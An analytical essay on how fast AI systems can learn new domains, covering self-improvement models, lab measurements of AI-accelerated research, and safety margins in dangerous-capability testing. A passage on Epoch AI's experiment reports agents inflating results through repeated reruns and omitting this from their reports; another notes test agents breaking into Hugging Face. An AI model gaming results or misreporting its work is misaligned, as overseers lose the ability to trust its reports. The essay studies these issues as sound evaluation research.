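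Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail. An OSWorld 2.0 task has about 27 checkpoints on average, and an agent with an independent 96% chance of passing each one would finish only about a third of such tasks. One mistake in an expense claim can keep the employee from being reimbursed, even if the agent did the rest correctly.

The evidence so far fits Patel's forecast, but it doesn't prove that copied software caused the improvement, because newer models also had better pre-training and reasoning. The test itself also relies partly on copies. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that the test uses mock websites and has a program play the user. A copy can reproduce the pages of a bank's website without its hidden fraud checks, so an agent may need some practice on the real website.

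Patel's harder cases are running a business, winning court cases, trading and winning elections. The results may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election with one speech changed. A lawyer who wins a case may never know which argument persuaded the judge.

Developers hope that practice on enough repeatable tasks will produce a general ability to plan and learn, which the AI can then apply to a business or a campaign. Patel thinks it is still unclear whether this will happen. He also thinks developers neglect a large source of real experience, since their models already work on millions of different assignments. Each copy would have to wait for its own results, but a developer could learn from all the copies at once. The results are hard to collect, though, because a user who receives a business plan seldom reports back a year later.

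### What intelligence can save in a laboratory

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, used a computer model to study how much an intelligent agent gains when every test takes a fixed time. The agent looks for discoveries that build on each other, testing one hypothesis after another. Its intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. If r is the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, then:

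**chance that a test leads to progress = β + (1 − β) × r**

Suppose 5% of the hypotheses are good. An agent with an intelligence of 0.1 makes progress in 14.5% of its tests, and one with an intelligence of 0.9 does so in 90.5%, so the second agent is about six times as fast. If each test takes a week and the project needs 20 successes, the less intelligent agent takes about 138 weeks, the more intelligent one takes about 22, and a perfect agent would still need 20.

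In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of model time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions that tests have a fixed length and that the agent runs them one at a time. But a good scientist looks for a faster test, or for one that answers several questions.

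Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. If a scientist can mix compounds without spoiling the result, ten tests are enough, because each test of a suitable mixture halves the number of possibilities and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The scientist can choose all ten mixtures beforehand and test them at the same time. If each test takes a day, this shortens the search from about a year and a half to one day, but it can't make the search shorter than a single test.

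That minimum varies widely. *E. coli* bacteria can divide about every 20 minutes, so one cell can become a million in roughly seven hours. Many human cells take about a day to divide in the laboratory, so the same growth would take nearly three weeks. At the extreme, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, as Luuk notes, though much of that delay came from the need to build a suitable machine.

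AI can avoid some experiments by predicting their results. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 had found a new way to predict the structure of capsids, the protein shells that can carry gene therapies into cells. It accurately modelled 28 of the 34 it attempted, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Biologists could use such predictions to discard poor designs early, but the result doesn't show how much time this would save. They would still have to make a promising capsid and test whether it delivered the therapy safely.

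Robots could shorten the physical work. On RoboDojo, a test that uses a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The newsletter post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that faster laboratory research depends on AI being able to act in the physical world. But even if a robot prepares samples all night, the cells in them will still take just as long to grow.

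### If thinking became 100 times faster

Suppose that a scientist's cycle of planning, experiment and analysis takes ten days, of which eight are thinking and two are waiting for the experiment. An AI then does the thinking 100 times as fast. The speed-up of the whole cycle is:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (share spent thinking ÷ speed-up of thinking + share spent on the experiment)**

Suppose thinking takes eight days of a ten-day learning cycle, and getting feedback from the outside world takes the other two. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would shorten the cycle to 2.08 days, less than two hours of which would be thinking. The cycle would be 1 ÷ (0.8 ÷ 100 + 0.2) = 4.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking would make it only five times as fast. The result depends heavily on how much of the original cycle is thinking. If it were 20% instead of 80%, the same AI would make the cycle only 1.25 times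 as fast.

The table shows what happens to a project of 50 experiments. Every row after the first includes the faster thinking.

| Change | Time for the project |
|---|---|
| None | 500 days |
| Thinking becomes 100 times faster | 104 days |
| Each experiment also takes one day instead of two | 54 days |
| Ten independent experiments run at once | about 10 days |
| Seven experiments run at once, but each step depends on the last | about 35 days |
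| Simulations lasting an hour replace 40 of the experiments | about 26 days |

Once an AI thinks quickly, equipment that shortens experiments saves more time than making the AI think even faster. Halving the length of each experiment would nearly halve the project's duration, while making the AI another 100 times faster would save only about four days.

Even when the choice of each experiment depends on the last result, a laboratory can save time by running the possible next experiments in advance. If every result is yes or no, it can run the first experiment, both possible second experiments and all four possible third experiments together. Those seven experiments complete three steps in one round, so 50 steps take 17 rounds. The number of experiments grows quickly, and completing ten steps in one round would take 1,023. The method doesn't work if the second experiment needs something that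 the first one produces, such as a new strain of bacteria.

Simulation saves the most time when it is accurate, but errors accumulate. If each of 40 simulated results has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 45%. A laboratory would have to check some of them along the way, and one early mistake could waste weeks. Building a good simulator also usually takes a lot of real data, so it is easiest in fields that laboratories have already studied thoroughly.

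### Six domains compared

Formal proof is the clearest case of work that AI can speed up without waiting for feedback from the outside world. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes a demonstration in which 1,000 copies of Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

An AI learning to persuade people can get replies from thousands of them within minutes and compare different arguments much as a website compares two designs. But people who agree in a chat may not vote differently months later. The AI could therefore learn quickly how to win agreement but much more slowly how to change behaviour.

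The times in the table are rough, and each domain includes easier and harder tasks.

| Domain | Time until feedback | Clarity of feedback | Can a computer simulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Seconds to minutes per game | Exact | Completely |
| Formal proof | Usually seconds to minutes per attempt | Exact, if the formal statement captures the question | Completely |
| Software | Minutes for tests, but months for some faults | Clear for tests, less so for security and ease of use | Mostly, using copies of programs and websites |
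| Persuasion | Seconds for a reply, but months for lasting effects | Noisy, and people may hide what they think | Partly, as far as the model understands people |
| Wet-lab biology (experiments on cells and other living material) | Hours to months | Often clear in a well-designed experiment, but results vary | Partly, and best for well-studied parts such as protein structures |
| Long-range political forecasting | Years | The outcome may be clear, but the reason for it seldom is | Hardly at all, though past events allow some practice |

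## Does each round of self-improvement make the next skill quicker to learn?

An AI that waits a week for every result can still learn a profession quickly if it needs only a few results. Some forecasters therefore expect it to start with AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and doesn't require waiting for cells to grow or patients to recover. It would then use that skill to design a better learning method, and a system trained with that method would master chemistry, law and other domains from much less experience. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very rapid AI progress, describes this route in detail in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

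Self-improvement can fail to make new skills quicker to learn in two ways. AI systems might not speed up AI research for long, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Or the research might produce models that are cheaper to run and better at programming, but still need as much experience as before to learn anything new.

### How shrinking times add up

Suppose the first skill takes an AI 60 days to learn, and each later skill takes half as long as the one before it. The second takes 30 days, the third 15, and so on. The total for n skills is:

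**total days = 60 + 30 + 15 + … = 120 × (1 − ½ⁿ)**

Suppose an AI takes 60 days to learn its first skill, and each later skill takes half as long as the one before. It would learn ten skills in 119.9 days, and the total would never reach 120 days however many more it learned. This limit depends heavily on how much faster the AI learns each time. If each skill took 90% as long as the one before, the total would approach 600 days. If the AI never became a better learner, every skill would add another 60 days.

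Suppose each skill also needs 10 days that greater intelligence can't shorten, perhaps for an experiment or a training run. The total time to learn n skills becomes 120 × (1 − ½ⁿ) + 10n days, which grows without limit as n increases.

| Skills learned | Total if all the time can shrink | Total with 10 fixed days per skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 70 days |
| 5 | 116 days | 166 days |
| 10 | just under 120 days | 220 days |
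| 100 | just under 120 days | 1,120 days |

From the fourth skill onwards, the fixed delay takes longer than the rest of the learning. The AI still gains a new skill roughly every ten days, which no human could match. A fixed delay stops learning from speeding up without limit, but progress is slow only if the delay is long. With a fixed delay of a year per skill, ten skills would take more than ten years.

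Separate copies of the AI could also study 100 professions at once, so that their ten-day delays overlap. Successive versions of an AI can't be developed in parallel, because each version has to exist before it can design the next. A fixed delay therefore slows self-improvement more than it slows a finished AI learning other subjects.

### When would software progress accelerate?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would happen if AI systems took over all of AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. Its simplest model starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month. Each paper makes the AI cheaper to run, and after two papers the same chips can run two copies. What happens next depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find:

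- If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes 6 papers, which two copies write in 3 months. The third takes 18 papers, which four copies write in 4.5 months. Progress slows down.
- If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the second takes 3 papers and 1.5 months, and the third takes about 1.1 months. Progress speeds up, and the model fits an endless series of doublings into 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months.

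Real software would reach physical limits long before the end of an endless series. But the model gives a clear condition for acceleration, which is that doubling the total research effort so far must more than double the efficiency of the software. Forethought uses r for the number of efficiency doublings that come from one doubling of effort. Each efficiency doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so:

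**time for the next doubling ÷ time for this one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

The table shows this formula's results when the first doubling takes 30 days and r stays constant. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes twice as long | 84 years |
| 0.7 | Takes 35% longer | 4.4 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 300 days |
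| 1.4 | Takes 18% less time | 144 days |
| 2 | Takes 29% less time | 99 days |

Estimates from past progress fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a likely range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. These figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as entirely new abilities, so Forethought raises its overall guess to between 1 and 4. It then lowers it to between 0.5 and 2 because a fixed supply of chips would make research harder.

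That final range covers the whole table, from 84 years to 99 days. The model shows what believers and sceptics would have to measure to settle their disagreement, but the measurements so far are too rough. Forethought thinks acceleration is fairly likely. The futurist Ramez Naam disagrees, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself.

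Even a process that is slowing down can be fast at first. With r at 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in just under a year. Evidence that r is slightly below 1 is therefore weak reassurance against a sudden jump in ability.

### More researchers, same chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. A laboratory that suddenly had a million AI researchers but no extra chips would have far more ideas than it could test. The estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments.

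Forethought has several replies. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. And a large AI workforce could check each experiment for mistakes beforehand, stop it as soon as the answer was clear, and study the results more thoroughly than people have time to.

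These replies are reasonable, but some methods help noticeably only in large models. In its 2026 essay, Forethought accepts that progress in algorithms might be half as fast if developers couldn't increase the computing power they use for training. That would halve r, which Forethought says could very plausibly prevent acceleration. For image recognition, for example, the estimated r would fall from 1.4 to 0.7, and ten doublings would take 4.4 years instead of 144 days.

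Evidence from inside OpenAI also suggests that chips are scarce. In its September report on automated research, the company named computing power as a limit that could matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In a later survey, described in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Their willingness to give up a larger share of staff than of computing power suggests that adding AI colleagues without more computing power may not help them very much.

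Training time is a similar obstacle, since pre-training a leading model can take months. It is the most obvious candidate for the fixed delay in the earlier calculation, but developers can choose to shorten it. If new algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for building a better model. A 60-day run would then take 20 days, the next about 7, and the whole series 90 days. This works only if every generation brings another large gain in efficiency, and using part of each gain to shorten training leaves less for making the model more capable.

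### Techniques that nobody has written about

Language models know a great deal about AI research because people have written so much about it. The Transformer, the network design behind most of today's language models, first appeared in a single paper, but a model learns about it from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. If an AI invented a replacement for the Transformer, it would have almost nothing to read about the new design. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". An AI might match human researchers on methods it learned from people but fall behind them on methods it invented itself.

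Writing the missing tutorials itself would help the AI, but a few good ones wouldn't be enough, because it needs to see an idea in many different contexts. Yang's experiment showed that teaching a model even a small body of material this way can take an enormous amount of synthetic text. A model with better sample efficiency would need much less, but the AI would first have to discover how to build one, and it would still need the extra text in the meantime.

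Very high-quality training data would also become harder to get. Developers now pay professionals to demonstrate their work, and they build practice tasks from software that people have written. An AI that had overtaken the professionals would have to produce better examples than any it had seen. It could do this by thinking longer about each example, or by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, but both use scarce computing power.

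Forethought argues that these problems would slow self-improvement but wouldn't stop it from accelerating, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If data problems made each step 50% longer, the times in the earlier example would become 90, 45 and 22.5 days, and the total would approach 180 days instead of 120. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the time.

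This argument holds for work that takes less time or compute as the AI improves. Writing millions of synthetic tutorials is probably an example, because more efficient software would write them with less compute. The argument doesn't hold for work that needs a fixed minimum of either. If each new method needed at least one full-scale training run to show that it worked, and that run couldn't be shortened, its length would limit the pace as the ten days did.

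### From AI research to other professions

An AI could become a brilliant AI researcher and still know little about how a particular factory or law firm works. Forethought's case that it could go on to learn other fields depends on the difference between a trained network and the procedure that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the same training procedure worked for both games in AlphaZero. Similarly, a learning method developed on programming and mathematics might work for accountancy, even if the programs and proofs taught the model nothing about it.

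Developers could test whether a learning method transfers to new domains while they are still working on it. They might develop it on programming problems, try it on a video game or an obscure accounting program, and keep changing it until it worked on both. As Forethought points out, evolution produced a human brain that can learn string theory without ever testing it on string theory. Developers who test for transfer therefore have an advantage over evolution. Byrnes makes a similar argument from the brain, but he thinks human researchers could find the better learning method with little work, whereas Forethought expects AI systems to find it.

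The main gap in the argument is that software can become more efficient in its use of computing power without needing fewer examples to learn a new skill. Forethought's r mostly describes how much computing power a given ability takes. If software becomes twice as efficient in that sense, a laboratory can run twice as many copies of the AI, but each copy may need just as many examples to learn chemistry. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training language models has improved over time.

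Atari games provide some evidence about sample efficiency itself. The 2025 report cites an analysis in which the amount of play a program needed to reach a given score halved every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement would take 5.5 to 10 years. An explosion in AI research might shorten that time considerably, but only if sample efficiency sped up along with everything else.

Even an AI that learns very well would need material from each profession. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. All professions could do this during the same four months. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion in AI research.

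Companies might refuse, because their private knowledge protects them from competitors. Forethought expects many to accept if the AI company pays enough or agrees to use the data only for them. An AI would also have to try some things for itself. Even a writer who expects an intelligence explosion allows months for this last step. The strong claim of days or weeks fits domains that already have good records or simulators much better than domains where data collection has to start from nothing.

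### What the laboratories have measured

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published two analyses in November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports on an investigation inside Anthropic. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's data on how well its base models predict text. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the results of Epoch AI's test of whether an AI could invent a new training method.

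| Source | Result | What it measures | Does it concern faster learning of new domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development work | Who does the work | No |
| Google DeepMind | No significant speed-up | Pace of progress on an internal index of abilities | Only indirectly |
| METR | Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before | Pace of progress on tests with clear answers | Only indirectly |
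| Cotra and Denain | OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 | How well base models predict OpenAI's code | Only indirectly |
| Owen and Bye | Two models achieved 15% and 2% of a human method's gain | Whether AI can invent a better training method | Yes, but only the step before it |

Anthropic's figure rose very quickly from under 1% in February. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision. The figure is also a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the whole would go only about 35% faster. Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Yet in August the company still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's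 *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR reached a higher estimate after spending 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

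Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR wasn't confident of this.

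Anthropic's staff guessed in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The answers could still be roughly right without contradicting the estimate for the whole company. If AI made half the work go 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the work as a whole would go only about 1.85 times as fast.

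Google DeepMind's findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's. AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's index of abilities had risen at a steady rate until Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment. In a later interview, published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

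Both DeepMind statements could be true. If each advance takes more work than the last, AI could do much of that work without the company progressing any faster than before. In Forethought's model, this happens when the growing AI workforce only just makes up for the growing difficulty. Kavukcuoglu's remark is therefore evidence that AI contributes to its own development, but the October data are better evidence about speed.

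### What a falling loss can show

The OpenAI data show pre-training loss, or log-perplexity, which is lower when a base model predicts unseen text better. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model.

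Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. AI need not have caused this acceleration. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, part of the faster fall is progress that would otherwise have come sooner.

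The loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being almost three years apart. Post-training and longer reasoning accounted for nearly all the progress between them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve, also notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

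To judge how quickly models can specialise, we need to know how much data each one needed to reach its loss, because a developer can lower the loss with more text or a larger network without getting more learning out of each example. Loss is still indirectly connected to learning speed, since better base models have sometimes been better at in-context learning. GPT-3, for instance, could pick up a task from a few examples. But a sevenfold change in the slope of this curve does not mean that models learn chemistry seven times as fast.

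### Can AI invent a better way to learn?

Epoch AI's experiment comes closest to testing the route, because AI agents had to improve the learning process itself, whereas PostTrainBench and RSI-Dojo mostly reward agents for applying known training methods well. Epoch asked the agents for a new method that could match self-distillation policy optimisation, a recently published technique that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. The agents had no internet access and had not seen the technique during training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time to think of ideas, code them, run experiments and improve on the results.

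On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put it at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and most of the improvement seemed to come from techniques Sol had already learned. Claude Fable 5's result of 2% was effectively no improvement.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Their records show that they knew this would make the result misleadingly high. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out of its report. An AI that used such results to improve itself could repeatedly adopt useless methods because it mistook them for progress.

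Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human technique in training but still couldn't fully match it. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reconstructing the technique. Fable 5.1 tried this too but gave up after several bad results. So even when the agents knew a good idea, they had trouble making it work.

Other tests found similar weaknesses. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with thousands of dollars and six days for each. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

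METR compared agents with people on a task with an exact score, training a small language model as fast as possible. People had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that, with budgets of up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. Agents were better value than people only on budgets up to about $3,300, so they could find small improvements cheaply but soon stopped finding good ideas.

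Agents are doing better at routine research work. OpenAI estimates that they completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. An agent that monitors training runs overnight saves researchers a lot of time, even if it contributes no original ideas.

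These results are not evidence of a long wait. Some of the tested models are already several generations old, and Owen and Bye think the tested models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have. OpenAI argues that progress could come as suddenly as it did in mathematics, where one improved base model began to solve one open problem after another. AI research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. OpenAI thinks a similar rush of discoveries in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027.

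There is also some direct evidence that newer models are better learners, since they improve much faster than older ones did during a few hours of work on EdgeBench. Self-improvement would have to produce this kind of gain to make each new skill quicker to learn, and the gain came within months. But EdgeBench did not measure how much AI systems had contributed to it, and human researchers were still directing the work at every laboratory that built the models.

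## What does fast specialisation mean for judging dangerous capabilities?

Before releasing a model, its developer usually tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The results apply only to the model as it was tested. People may use it for a year or more, during which the developer may train it further, customers may connect it to new tools, and anyone can fine-tune it if the weights are public. If a few weeks of directed training could make a model expert in a domain where it had done poorly, a low score before release would be weak evidence of safety.

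A low score can mislead because testers failed to bring out a skill the model already had, or because the model learned the skill after the test. Short fine-tuning runs and repeated attempts can often reveal a latent skill, but they can't reveal one the model has yet to learn, so testers also have to estimate how much skill someone could add, how soon and at what cost.

### How much cheap improvements add

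Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early estimate. They reviewed published results on techniques that people apply after pre-training, such as teaching a model to use a search engine or showing it solved examples. To compare techniques that researchers had tested on different tasks, they worked out how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement:

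**compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed without the technique ÷ training compute used with it**

In one case, a model with six billion weights made 100 attempts at each school mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned checker picked the best. It beat a fine-tuned model with 175 billion weights, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 26-fold. Training the checker took only about 0.05% of the compute used for pre-training, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

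Most of the techniques helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute, and some helped as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as pre-training. If developers increased their training compute fourfold every year, a fivefold increase would take about 14 months and a twentyfold increase about 26 months.

These figures probably overstate what outsiders could add to a current model. Davidson and colleagues relied on other people's experiments, and the inventors of a technique tend to test it where it works best. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Developers now build many of these techniques into their models before release, which leaves less for others to gain.

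Later experiments give stronger evidence that specialisation is cheap than that it brings large gains. The short training runs in *s1* and PostTrainBench raised scores a great deal, but mainly by drawing on skills the models already had. These models had also received little or no training in reasoning. Large gains would be harder to get from a model that its developer has already trained heavily.

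### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI ran such a test before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed the attacker had skilled engineers, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of chip time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

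The researchers trained private versions of the model to be as capable as possible in each domain. They compared these versions with o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights are not public, and with three open models from Chinese developers. OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either domain.

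Training raised many of the biology scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The model still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and about the same as o3 on tests by an outside organisation. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological risk from open models, but would not greatly advance what those models could do.

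The cybersecurity scores barely changed. Every version of the model failed every simulated attack on a computer network unless it received hints. It usually failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon. Directed practice did not correct these general weaknesses, which had little to do with security.

The cybersecurity result is evidence against the claim that a model can quickly become expert in any domain. But it also suggests how a dangerous skill could appear suddenly. If poor planning limits a model's hacking, its successor may be much better at hacking just because it plans better, even if it knows little more about security.

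Someone else might still have made gpt-oss-120b more capable. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and that they gave the model only simple tools. They did not give the rival open models the same training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models. OpenAI was also judging a model it wanted to release. The study is nevertheless more informative than an ordinary pre-release test, because it specifies how much effort the attacker could make. The claim that a model can't do something is much stronger if it holds even after a million dollars of specialised training.

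### How large should a safety margin be?

Davidson and colleagues recommended treating test results as a lower bound and acting before a model reaches a dangerous level. The necessary margin depends on how fast models are improving, how long it is until the next test, and how much specialised training could add:

**alert level = danger level − (growth per month × months until the next test) − gain from specialised training**

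In an invented example, a score of 60 is dangerous and scores rise by 2 points a month. The next test is six months away, and fine-tuning could add 10 points. The developer should then respond at a score of 38, which is 60 minus 12 points of growth before the next test and 10 points from fine-tuning. In practice, nobody knows the growth rate or the gain from fine-tuning very accurately.

Anthropic once used a sixfold buffer and spent 1% of compute on bringing out a model's abilities in tests, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It dropped both figures in October 2024. On a page about changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. A sixfold buffer might also have been too small, since some of the techniques that Davidson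 and colleagues reviewed produced gains of more than twentyfold on particular tests.

At the same time, Anthropic began requiring tests less often. It had required them every three months, but found that this rushed its staff and left less time for improving the tests. The 2024 policy allowed six months of post-training improvements, or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), between tests. Testing less often can produce better tests, but it also leaves more time for a model to improve unnoticed.

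Under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it finds that a model it uses only internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis of that model.

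Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets alert levels much like the one in the formula. They should warn the company if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Google checks whether versions of a model have become materially more capable after post-training runs, and it may test more often if progress is using up its safety buffer. It also accepts that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to bring out dangerous abilities. Its assessment rules don't specify how large the buffer must be.

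OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, similarly treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company also adds safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This approach avoids the need to predict a precise buffer, but it still depends on somebody running the right test in time.

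Other companies have paid less attention to the problem. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 company policies with safeguards for released models, but only nine that cover how often to test and seven that cover how to bring out a model's full abilities.

### Danger before release

A model can also become dangerous while its developer is still training it. In August 2026, after testing its unreleased Astra model for a few days, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability. Critical models include those that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had rated none of its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, above High. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a High model before release,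 and for a Critical model during development too.

OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. In July, agents in another of its tests had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI planned to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and is also revising its framework. An AI with internet access can do harm during training or testing, so a safety test just before release would have come too late for both problems.

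### The rise in hacking skill

Claude Mythos Preview shows how fast a dangerous ability can advance between models. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

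Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them measuring the ability to exploit software flaws, and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If a developer had left a margin for six months of normal progress, a model seven months ahead would have used it all up at once.

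Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but people were also searching much harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that earlier AI tools had already checked.

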